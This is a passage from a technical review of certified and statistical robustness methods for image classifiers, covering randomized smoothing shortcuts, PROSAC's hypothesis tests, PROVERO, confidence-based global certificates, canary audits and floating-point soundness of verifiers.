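Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from a single pass over the clean picture. On separate images they compare its predictions with real votes and work out how much to subtract so that the prediction is rarely too high. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of what full sampling gives, and the computation saved makes up for the training after about 100,000 pictures. But the guarantee applies across pictures drawn at random from the same source, so it doesn't cover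 a picture that an attacker has chosen. The surrogate is also an ordinary network, so a small change to the picture could alter its prediction even when the real vote would stay the same. Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a similar limit on the average error, and reduce the work per picture from 2,000 runs of the network to 51.

Lin and colleagues' faster method has a more serious problem because it simulates the votes, but the theorem needs a lower bound on the share of real votes. The method treats the network as linear around the picture, estimates how noise would spread the scores, and draws votes from that estimate. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, they report 81.1% certified accuracy at 0.7 seconds per picture, without training on noise. When they counted real votes for a network with ordinary training at the same σ, the correct label had a certified majority for only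 8.4% of pictures, even at radius 0. The 81.1% therefore can't be the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier that the theorem describes.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a formula to compute a certified radius from a pretrained network's features, so they need no votes. Their guarantee depends on a limit on how much the network can amplify a small change to the image.

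In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine noise with a Lipschitz limit. They average the network's scores over its internal randomness and certify a radius equal to a quarter of the gap between the top two averages. With σ = 0.25 they report 56.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. Their comparison with other methods is hard to trust because it includes smoothing methods that supposedly certify some pictures at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.25, which would take about seven billion unanimous votes per picture under the standard formula.

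### Discarded votes

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual certificate can be false if a system tries to improve the vote by discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure. Suppose the system discards nine of every ten copies and "dog" wins 90% of the rest. "Dog" then has only 9% of all the copies, and the proof applies to that 9%. The 90% share can change much faster when the picture shifts, because the shift also changes how many copies the system discards.

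Khilji and colleagues tested this on a published CIFAR-10 system with σ = 0.25, keeping only noisy copies with a confidence above 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, computing the vote share from only the remaining copies gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.07%. Counting the discarded copies in the total, which makes the calculation valid, gave 32.02% for the same filtered classifier. Without any filter, the figure was 39.17%, so the filter lowered the accuracy that could be validly certified. For 12 of 128 pictures, they found changes inside the claimed radius that altered the label. One confirmed change is enough to disprove a certificate, but the 128 pictures don't give a reliable failure rate for the whole test set, and the search could have missed other failures.

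### The chance of error and the model covered

Each certificate in Cohen and colleagues' experiments has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. A laboratory that certifies 10,000 pictures this way should expect no more than ten false certificates, which would inflate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average. Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate rules out smoothing where security requires an absolute guarantee, and that lowering it takes many more votes. No number of votes brings the rate to zero, but the increase needed to lower it is modest, at least when the votes are unanimous. At σ = 0.25, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius for 10,000 votes from 0.80 to 0.75, and doubling the number of votes restores it.

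A deployed system needs far fewer votes to give a label than to issue a certificate. With 100 votes and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per picture and abstained on 12% of them, compared with 1% at 10,000 votes. An attacker can cause abstentions without breaking any certificate by finding a change that brings the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's true label stays the same, but the system often abstains because it can't determine which label is ahead.

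The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, as Cullen and colleagues point out. If a developer runs the base classifier once on each picture, without noise or votes, FGSM or PGD may fool it with a change well inside the certified radius. So a PGD score for the base classifier and a certified accuracy for the smoothed one can't be used as upper and lower bounds on the same classifier's robust accuracy. To get an upper bound for the smoothed classifier, a tester has to attack its vote, averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture at each step.

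## Statistical certificates built from attack results

A tester who attacks 1,000 images learns how many of them the attack succeeds on. A statistical certificate extends that result to the population the images were drawn from and limits the chance that an unsafe model passes. It needs no more access to the network than the attack does, so it works on networks too large to verify by proof. PROSAC (Feng et al., 2024) certifies a model against one named attack. The statistics are sound, but a model that passes under one attack can still fail on every image under another. Two related methods, PROVERO and probably approximately global robustness, sample different things and support different conclusions.

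### The quantity PROSAC tests

Feng and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability that a model labels a random image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it:

R(λ) = P[ F(x) = y and F(attacked x) ≠ y ]

Here λ stands for the attack's adjustable settings, such as the step size in PGD. The probability also covers the attack's own random choices, such as its starting point. Since the attacker chooses the settings, the figure that matters is the highest risk over all of them:

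**R\* = max over λ of R(λ)**

Feng and colleagues fix the perturbation budget in advance rather than treating it as one of the settings, because nobody could limit the risk from an attacker who may choose any budget.

The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the model is unsafe, meaning that R\* is above a limit α. The tester attacks n images that were not used in training and converts the number of failures into a p-value, which is small when an unsafe model would be unlikely to have so few failures. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the framework on which PROSAC builds, gives the condition for a valid p-value: if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is u or lower is at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. A tester who passes a model only when p ≤ ζ will therefore pass an unsafe one with probability at most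 ζ. A model that passes is called (α, ζ)-safe.

### From failures to a p-value

For a single setting, PROSAC computes two p-values and uses the smaller. Suppose k of the n images fail, and let r be k/n, or α if k/n is larger. The two values are

- Hoeffding: exp(−n × h), where h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α));
- Bentkus: e × P[ Bin(n, α) ≤ k ], where Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability α, and e is about 2.718.

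With 1,000 images and α = 10%, a model at the limit would fail on about 100 images. If the tested model fails on 77, then r = 0.077 and h = 0.00317, so the Hoeffding value is exp(−3.17), or about 0.042. The chance of 77 or fewer failures at the limit is 0.0073, which makes the Bentkus value 0.020. The table gives both values and the exact binomial probability for other counts.

| Failures in 1,000 | Hoeffding | Bentkus | Exact binomial | PROSAC result at ζ = 0.05 |
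|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.007 | pass |
| 78 | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.010 | pass |
| 80 | 0.094 | 0.048 | 0.018 | pass |
| 81 | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.023 | fail |
| 84 | 0.224 | 0.132 | 0.049 | fail |
| 85 | 0.270 | 0.165 | 0.061 | fail |

A model with 78 failures would not pass on the Hoeffding value alone. The Bentkus value raises the limit to 80, and the exact binomial calculation would raise it to 84. The two formulas were designed for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, but here each image either fails or doesn't. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), the source of the combined formula, recommends always using the exact calculation in that case. PROSAC is therefore stricter than necessary, passing a model whose true failure rate is exactly 10% about 1.8% of the time, although ζ permits 5%. The simplest valid formula, exp(−2n(α − r)²), which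 *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses for teaching, allows only 61 failures.

If r were not capped at α, the test would pass some very bad models. The Hoeffding formula measures how far r is from α in either direction, so 150 failures would give a p-value of about 0.000005 without the cap, compared with 1 with it.

Failing the test doesn't show that a model is unsafe. With 1,000 images, a model whose true risk is 9% fails about 85% of the time, and one with a risk of 8% fails nearly half the time. More images help, since with 10,000 a model would pass under the exact calculation with up to about 950 failures, or 9.5%. Much lower limits also need large samples. At α = 0.1%, a model tested on 10,000 images could have only four failures and still pass.

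If 117 or more of the 1,000 images fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the risk under this attack is above 10%. The same confidence applies to the best possible attack, because its risk is at least as high. A low count does not give an upper limit on the risk under other attacks.

### One verdict for many settings

When an attack has several settings, PROSAC computes a p-value for each and keeps the largest, so the model has to pass under all of them. This needs no correction for multiple testing. An unsafe model has a risk above α under at least one setting, and it passes under that setting with probability at most ζ, so it passes overall with probability at most ζ.

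Angelopoulos and colleagues instead look for at least one setting of a model that keeps its error rate low. Each extra setting they test is another chance to accept a bad one by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of such a mistake by the number of settings, so testing 100 settings with a permitted chance of 5% would require a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each accepted setting.

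The tester may also want to find the largest budget at which a model passes, which again requires many tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure in which the tester fixes the order of budgets in advance, starts from the smallest and stops at the first failure. The chance of certifying any unsafe budget then stays at or below ζ without a correction. The tester would lose this protection by skipping a failure and accepting a larger budget that happens to pass.

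Taking the maximum over settings assumes that the attacker uses the same setting on every image. A real attacker can try several and keep whichever works. Suppose the risk limit is 10%, one step size breaks 60 of 1,000 images, and another breaks 60 different ones. The classifier passes easily at each setting, but an attacker who tries both breaks 120 images, enough for the tester to conclude that the risk is above 10%. The tester can fix this by defining the attack as the set of all attempts and counting an image as failed if any of them succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

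### Whether the search finds the worst setting

If the list of settings is short, the tester can run them all. When two settings can each take many values, Feng and colleagues use a search called GP-UCB. After each trial, it fits a smooth surface to the p-values found so far and estimates how uncertain the surface is at every untried combination. It then tries the combination with the highest sum of estimated p-value and weighted uncertainty. This concentrates the trials on combinations that look damaging or remain unexplored.

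The search can miss the worst setting, and the algorithm makes this problem worse by returning the average of the p-values from all its rounds instead of the largest. If 49 rounds give 0.01 and one gives 0.8, the average is 0.026, and the model passes even though the tester has found a setting under which it should fail.

Feng and colleagues deal with the gap between the average and the true maximum by lowering the pass mark from ζ to

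ζ′ = ζ − (search error) − δ

where δ is the probability that the search does worse than its error bound. They prove that (α, ζ)-safety then holds, provided that the p-values vary smoothly with the settings and the search runs long enough for ζ′ to be positive. But they give the search error only up to unstated constants, so a tester can't calculate the new pass mark from the theorem. The requirement could be severe. If the constants were 1, the complexity term in the formula were also 1 and δ were 0.01, the search error after 50 rounds, the number used in the experiments, would be above 0.3. Bringing it below 0.04 would take more than 3,500 rounds.

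P-values are also a poor target for a search. The p-value is below one in ten million at both 20 failures and 50, so the objective is almost flat even though the damage more than doubles. The search would probably do better to maximise the number of failures and convert only the final count to a p-value. Either way, the tester should report the highest p-value found and claim the guarantee only for the settings that were run.

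### The ImageNet experiments

Feng and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,000 ImageNet images with α = 10% and ζ = 5%. Nine had no adversarial training: three ResNets, three vision transformers (ViTs) and three transformers adapted from CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and captions. The other three were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The attacks were AutoAttack and Square, both with default settings, and NES, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores and has two adjustable settings. The search over these two settings started from nine combinations and ran for 50 rounds.

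Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.026, ResNet-34 passed but the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 failed. Of the three ViTs, only the smallest failed. ResNet-34 passed up to a budget of about 0.027, and the smallest ViT up to about 0.022. These budgets are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of length 0.027 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by less than a fiftieth of one brightness step.

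ResNet-50 did far better under NES:

| ℓ2 budget | p-value | Result at ζ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.000 | pass |
| 0.15 | 0.009 | pass |
| 0.16 | 0.029 | pass |
| 0.17 | 0.134 | fail |
| 0.18 | 0.346 | fail |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the network counts as safe up to a budget of 0.16 against NES but already fails at 0.026 against AutoAttack, so the choice of attack changes the certified budget by a factor of more than six.

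The paper gives identical p-values for GP-UCB and for a "dense grid" at these five budgets. It describes this grid as a finer grid of budgets, so the match may not be an independent check on the search. If the grid covered the attack's settings, the match would be good evidence that the search had found the worst one.

Adversarially trained ResNets passed at larger budgets than ordinary ones, and the larger ViTs did better than all the ResNets. ResNet size made little difference. The CLIP networks did worse than ordinary ViTs despite being trained on more data. Feng and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper names other attacks, including PGD and GenAttack, and again finds that ViTs are generally more robust than ResNets and large models are generally more robust than small ones.

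If one network passes and another fails, this is weak evidence that the networks differ, because their results can differ by a single image, the 81st failure.

### Attacks outside the certificate

The theorems in the PROSAC paper fix the attack, the budget and the norm, and the paper describes its goal as robustness "against a specific adversarial attack". It doesn't support Feng's statement in an AIhub interview, *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), that a PROSAC certificate covers "any kind of attack".

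Zhao and colleagues give an example of a network that collapsed during FGSM training. FGSM lowered its accuracy by only 4.18 points. If FGSM corrected none of the network's original mistakes, the adversarial risk under FGSM is 4.18%, or about 42 failures in 1,000 images. The network would almost certainly qualify as (10%, 5%)-safe under FGSM, even though PGD breaks every image at the same budget.

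Specifying a stronger attack in the certificate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Talluri lists the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as the most consequential untested one in the field, since new attacks routinely find failures missed by sets that once seemed sufficient. A PROSAC certificate remains true when a better attack appears, because it never covered that attack, but it may no longer be useful to a buyer.

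### Wrong labels and the wrong population

Adversarial risk counts only images that the model gets right before the attack. A model that is always wrong has no such images, so it has zero failures and a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Models that are merely inaccurate benefit too:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Broken by the attack | 81 | 80 |
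| Still correct | 719 | 520 |
| Result | fail | pass |

Model A is much more useful under attack, but only Model B gets a certificate. A tester should therefore report clean accuracy beside the result. Subtracting the adversarial risk from clean accuracy gives a lower limit on accuracy under the named attack, so a model with 80% clean accuracy and at most 10% risk has at least 70% accuracy under that attack. If both figures come from a sample, each has a chance of error, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the two.

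Counting every misclassification as a failure would also solve the problem, but α would then have to change. No model with less than 90% clean accuracy could meet a 10% limit, so most robust ImageNet networks would fail even without an attack.

The calculation also assumes that the test images are independent draws from the population of images people will use the model on. A thousand frames from ten videos aren't independent, because neighbouring frames tend to fail together. Photographs from the internet don't represent the images a factory camera takes. If the populations of test images and images in use differ by at most Λ in total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two), the risk can rise by at most Λ. A 10% limit on the risk becomes 15% when Λ is 5%, but Λ is hard to measure for photographs.

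Even when every assumption holds, ζ is not the probability that a certified model is unsafe. Feng and colleagues offer that reading "loosely", but it can be badly wrong. Suppose a laboratory uses the exact calculation on 100 models, 90 with a risk just above 10% and ten with a risk of 8%. On average, about four unsafe models and seven safe ones pass, so more than a third of the certificates are wrong. Repeated testing also makes a false certificate more likely, since a developer who tests an unsafe model on 20 fresh samples and reports only the best result has up to a 64% chance of getting a pass.

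### Counting proofs instead of failed attacks

A population certificate can cover every attack within the budget if the tester counts proofs. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives the statistical step for certificates against random changes, and it works equally well for proofs against all changes. If s of m independent examples have a certificate, then with probability at least 1 − ψ, the certified share of the population is at least

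**s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) )**

AD-CERT, the network trained for easy proofs, had 65.08% certified accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. With ψ = 5%, the formula subtracts 1.36 points. If those images are a fair sample, at least 63.7% of the population keeps the correct label under every change within the budget, including changes that no current attack can find. PROSAC can't support that conclusion for any network, but it can test networks for which nobody has a useful proof.

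### PROVERO: the share of failing changes

PROVERO and probably approximately global robustness also rely on random samples, but neither estimates the share of images that an attack breaks.

| | PROSAC | PROVERO | Probably approximately global robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Images from a population | Changed versions of one image | Images from a population |
| Check on each item | Does the named attack break it? | Is its label wrong? | How far away is the nearest error? |
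| Main assumption | The test images represent use | The chosen random changes are the relevant ones | The images represent use, and the distances are right |
| Conclusion | Few images fall to this attack | Few changes to this image cause an error | Few confident predictions have an error nearby |

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVERO, which draws points uniformly from the allowed region around an image and tests whether the share that the network gets wrong, called the adversarial density, is small enough. The tester sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns yes if the density is at most θ and no if it is above θ + η. It gives no guarantee for densities in between.

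Estimating the density to within a fixed tolerance can take about 55 million samples when η = 0.1% and δ = 1%. PROVERO avoids most of this sampling by running easier tests first. With θ at 10% and a true density of 30%, it might test whether the density is below 15% or above 25%, which takes a few thousand samples. It narrows the gap between the two thresholds only if the result is unclear. Baluta and colleagues needed 4,246 samples in this example.

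PROVERO reached an answer in more than 95% of cases across 33 networks for handwritten digits and five large ImageNet networks, using roughly 660,000 samples per image for VGG-16. ERAN, a tool that attempts proofs, timed out on all five ImageNet networks and was inconclusive for more than half of the digit images at budgets above 0.05. But PROVERO was solving a much easier problem, because it can tolerate an enormous number of harmful changes if they make up a small enough share of the region, whereas a single harmful change rules out a proof.

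The linear classifier from the discussion of FGSM shows the difference. At ε = 8/255, one step of FGSM, the weakest standard attack, turns its margin of 0.5 negative, while random changes within the same budget typically shift the margin by only about 0.01. The density of errors is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹, so PROVERO would return yes for this image at any threshold a tester could use.

Density is still the right measure when the changes are random, such as noise in a camera. Researchers now usually call its complement, the share of changes that leave the label correct, probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues. *PRBench* (2025) argues that many applications only need the risk of errors to stay below an acceptable level. Baluta and colleagues add that a smoothed classifier depends on how often the base network errs on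 noisy copies, rather than on the nearest single error. They describe density as independent of any particular attack, because computing it takes only random samples and the network's outputs.

Baluta and colleagues also proposed using the measure to compare networks' resistance to attack. For each image, they found the largest budget at which the density stayed below 0.1% and compared it with the smallest budget at which PGD succeeded. The correlation averaged 0.86. However, they calculated it separately for each network from 25 images, so it shows that the same images tend to be hard for both methods. It doesn't establish whether the measure ranks different networks correctly. They also caution that the measure is technically different from the distance to the nearest error.

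### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use a network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label, to predict how robust it will be on new images. For each sampled image, they record the confidence and use an attack or a verifier to get the distance to the nearest change that alters the label.

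Suppose none of the sampled images classified with a confidence of at least 0.9 has an error closer than 2/255. The certificate then limits how often new images with that confidence have an error that close. In the main experiments, the limit was 1%, at a statistical confidence level of 99%. The certificate covers every combination of classifier confidence and distance at once, so the tester can choose the combination after seeing the data.

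The proof treats each image as a point on a chart, with confidence on one axis and distance to an error on the other. Each pair of confidence and distance thresholds defines a corner of the chart containing the counterexamples, which are confident predictions with an error too close. A large enough random sample is very likely to be an ε-net, meaning that it includes a point from every corner that holds at least a share ε of the population (ε here is not a perturbation budget). If the sample is an ε-net, any corner with no sampled point holds a share below ε. Dividing that corner's share by the share of images that reach the required confidence gives the failure rate among confident predictions. With ε = 0.01% and at least 1% of images at that confidence, the rate is below 1%.

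This took 989,534 images. A single combination fixed in advance would need only about 50,000 for the same ε, so most of the images are needed to allow the combination to be chosen later. The number of images needed doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, because the chart always has two dimensions.

The certificate's scope depends on how the tester measures the distance to the nearest error. PGD can miss the nearest error, so a certificate based on it has the same weakness as PROSAC's. A verifier proves that no error exists within a certain distance, so a certificate based on one is valid against all attacks. Blohm and colleagues relaxed the limit to 5% when they used a verifier, and sampled 31,635 images. This took about four hours for a digit network with 1.7 million weights. With PGD, they handled a CIFAR-10 network with 9.5 million weights in about five hours.

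Neither version checks whether the label is right, so a confident mistake can count as robust. The guarantee also applies only to images drawn from the population. An attacker can look for an altered image on which the network is confident, and the 1% limit does not cover an image chosen that way.

Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantees on 10,000 unseen images per trial. The guarantees appeared to fail in 19 of 230 trials, or 8.3%, compared with the permitted 1%, although some of these apparent failures could be due to chance in the test images. The researchers suggest that unrepresentative data explain most of them. Excluding the two set-ups with the most failures, they count five in 180 trials, or 2.8%, which they consider close to 1%.

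The likeliest cause is the sample itself. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so Blohm and colleagues made up the numbers by adding random noise to validation images, and the result isn't a million independent photographs. They prove that if the sampled and real populations differ by Λ, the limit on the failure rate rises to

**(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)**

where p is the minimum share of images at the required confidence. With ε = 0.01% and p = 1%, a Λ of just 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to about 12%.

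## Audits of scores and certificates

A robustness score can hide a group of very fragile images. Jung and Szyller looked for such images in 2026 by planting mislabelled pictures in the training data. Small changes reversed 91.1% of the wrong labels that one network had learned, but when the network misclassified similar images with correct training labels, its predictions were just as easy to change. Rounding errors are a bigger problem for certificates because they can make a proof that is correct on paper false for the network a computer actually runs. Researchers also disagree about whether small ℓp changes (those measured by norms such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞) are worth certifying, which affects a certificate's usefulness but not its truth.

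### Relabelled training images

Privacy researchers plant unusual records, called canaries, in training data to find out how much a model reveals about them. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, adapted this idea to robustness. They first train a reference network on the unaltered data. For each training image, they take the margin m over the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score, and compute

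**s = m − ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)**

where gᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes with pixel value i. This is the lowest margin within the budget according to the linear approximation behind FGSM. They pick the images with the lowest s and replace each correct label with the runner-up, so a picture of a dog might get the label "cat". The pixels stay the same. Then they train the network that they want to audit on the altered data.

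The audit uses only the canaries to which the trained network gives the planted label. It runs 20 steps of PGD on each canary to restore the original label, and the recovery rate is the share for which this succeeds. On CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller relabelled 500 training images (1%) and allowed changes of up to 8/255. They compared recovery with ordinary attack success, the share of correctly classified test images that PGD turns into errors. They tested PGD training and two of its variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a term that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and MART puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong.

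| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Ordinary attack success | Canaries with the planted label | Recovered, of those | Recovered, of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

For the PGD-trained network, half the budget was enough to recover 61.13% of the canaries that had the planted label. Recovery was also stable, staying between 88.45% and 91.10% over three training runs with different random seeds. It was close to 90% for each of three sets of canaries selected using different reference networks, although the sets were mostly different.

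### What the canaries show about ordinary images

Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic weaknesses, but the 36.8% for ordinary attacks and the 91.1% for canary recovery measure different things. An ordinary attack makes the classifier mislabel a typical test image that it had labeled correctly. Canary recovery corrects the label of a misclassified training image, chosen because its low s suggested it was close to a decision boundary. That correction is no use to an attacker, and the high recovery rate is not surprising, because a low s is a prediction that a small change will move the image across that boundary.

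Their control experiment supports this reading. They matched each canary with a training image of the same class and a similar s, whose label they left unchanged. The network confused 23.80% of these images with the runner-up, and PGD corrected 99.16% of those mistakes. The average change needed was 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. Relabelling therefore made the wrong answer more common but did not make it easier to reverse.

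In another experiment, they varied how often each canary appeared in the training data. Recovery fell as the network learned the wrong label better, from 65.88% for canaries left out of training to 65.60% for those that appeared once and 35.88% for those that appeared ten times.

The comparison between training methods also depends on which canaries are counted. TRADES looks much more robust than PGD training if only canaries whose planted label the network learned are counted, but the two are almost equal if all 500 are counted. The TRADES-trained network learned nearly every planted label, probably including many that the PGD-trained network was too resistant to learn, so the recovery rates for learned canaries cover different kinds of image.

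The audit shows that a very small change is enough to make the network misclassify some images, which an average at one budget can't reveal. A robust accuracy of 51% at 8/255 means that at least 49% of images fail at that budget, but some of them may fail at 1/255. A tester can find this out with less work by recording the smallest budget at which each ordinary test image fails. This also tests the network that the developer will deploy, whereas a canary audit trains a new one. With PGD training, the canaries lowered clean accuracy from 84.22% to 81.16%.

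Jung and Szyller also audited two kinds of certificate. For randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25, the mean certified radius was 0.449 on regular images and 0.061 on canaries. By the smoothing formula, these radii correspond to vote shares of about 96% and 60%. The other network was trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear relaxation. Its mean ℓ∞ radius was about 11.7/255 on regular images and 2.3/255 on canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero.

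PGD found no violated certificate, since it never recovered the original label within a positive certified radius. However, this test covered at most 234 canaries for smoothing and 164 for CROWN-IBP, and PGD can miss errors. A working certifier should give small radii for images near a decision boundary. The certificates on these canaries also apply to the planted label, so a larger radius would only have meant that the wrong label was stable under larger perturbations.

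### Planted errors in verifiers

Planted errors are a better test of proof software because the tester knows the right answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify a total of 206 altered images chosen in advance, while using adversarial training to remove errors that an attack would easily find. If a verifier reports that a network is robust for the original version of an image it was trained to misclassify, that result must be wrong, even if no other tool can find the error. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

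The 2023 verification competition showed why such a test is useful. Marabou marked every task on a set of vision transformers as proved, and no other tool found an error. Those results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues mixed ordinary images in with the affected ones so that developers couldn't assume every task contained an error. The competition version lacked this protection for a year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every task in the set has a counterexample, so developers could know in advance that any claimed proof was false. The 2026 description by Ladner and colleagues omits that statement and adds a residual network.

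### Proofs over real numbers on computers that round

Most proofs treat a network's weights and scores as exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterward gives 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce different scores. The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when a proof has almost no margin.

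Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, confirmed that floating-point error can invalidate a robustness proof. They prepared images that an exact verifier could only just prove robust, then ran the networks with five common software implementations. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a change within the budget that altered the label despite the proof. Because they chose borderline images, this isn't a failure rate for ordinary photographs. CROWN, a verifier whose looser bounds leave some margin for error, verified 29 of 32 ordinary digits and none of the borderline versions. However, it gave false proofs for a network that Jia and Rinard had built to mislead it.

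Rounding in the certifier's calculations can also make a certificate wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports classification errors inside the computed radius in more than 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers and 15% on a digit-classification network. To prevent this, it proposes interval arithmetic that rounds outwards. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes models that receive smoothing certificates for inputs with classification errors nearby, and gives a corrected procedure that adds almost no computation.

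Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even if a verifier rounds carefully and correctly bounds the scores of the ideal network, the deployed network may behave differently. They built networks whose behaviour changes with the hardware or software that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. This matters most to buyers who don't trust the supplier of the weights.

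### A certifier that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds rounding to the fastest kind of proof. An ordinary Lipschitz check passes an image if its margin is larger than L × ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is an ℓ2 radius. A network that rounds has no such L, because rounding can push the scores for two almost identical images a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore keeps the L of the ideal network and subtracts two allowances:

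**computed margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0**

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every image within the radius. The ideal margin falls by at most L × ε between the original and an altered image, so the computed margin falls by at most E₁ + L × ε + E₂. Suppose the computed margin at the original is 0.50, L × ε is 0.45, and E₁ and E₂ are 0.03 each. The ordinary check passes because 0.50 is more than 0.45, but the new one fails because the three terms add up to 0.51.

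Murray wrote the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The main theorem covers fully connected networks under standard rounding rules. If an image passes the certifier's check, and a separate test rules out numbers too large for the format, then no image the computer can represent within the radius gets a different label. The proofs assume some standard properties of matrix norms, and the theory does not cover hardware with unusual rounding rules. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has proved correct, though Murray checked part of it against an earlier, formally verified certifier and found identical results.

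That earlier certifier uses exact arithmetic and assumes that the network does too. Murray looked for certificates that are false because of this assumption. On three normally trained networks, such certificates existed only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii.

Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the old certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered networks that classify clothing and CIFAR-10 images, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, respectively. The new certifier rejects every image on the altered networks at those radii, including the 598 with refuted certificates, so its rejections don't separate the false certificates from the true ones.

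On normal networks, the allowances usually cost little certified accuracy. Murray compared the results with those of ERAN, another public tool that accounts for rounding:

| Images | Murray, ideal arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurement | ERAN, ideal arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
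| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

"With measurement" means that Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure its rounding errors instead of assuming the worst case. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large mainly because the allowances for rounding error grow with the ℓ2 norm of the pixel values, which is about 207 times the certified radius there. A network of the same design lost less than one point on the 62-class character set, where the ratio is 35.

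Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, after a calculation of 5 to 91 seconds for each network. ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor.

The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN had to cover a smaller set of changes, and Murray gave it a lenient rounding allowance because its own 32-bit setting certified at most 0.02% of images correctly on four of the five networks. But all five networks had been trained for Lipschitz proofs, which suits Murray's method. Neither tool lost any certified accuracy to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in deployed networks.

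### Are small changes worth certifying?

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) summarises critics' objections to the usual ℓp budgets as a model of real attackers. Critics say the budgets are too narrow because real attackers needn't keep their changes small, and too generous because they let the attacker adjust every pixel. For example, researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and made road-sign classifiers misread stop signs with patches.

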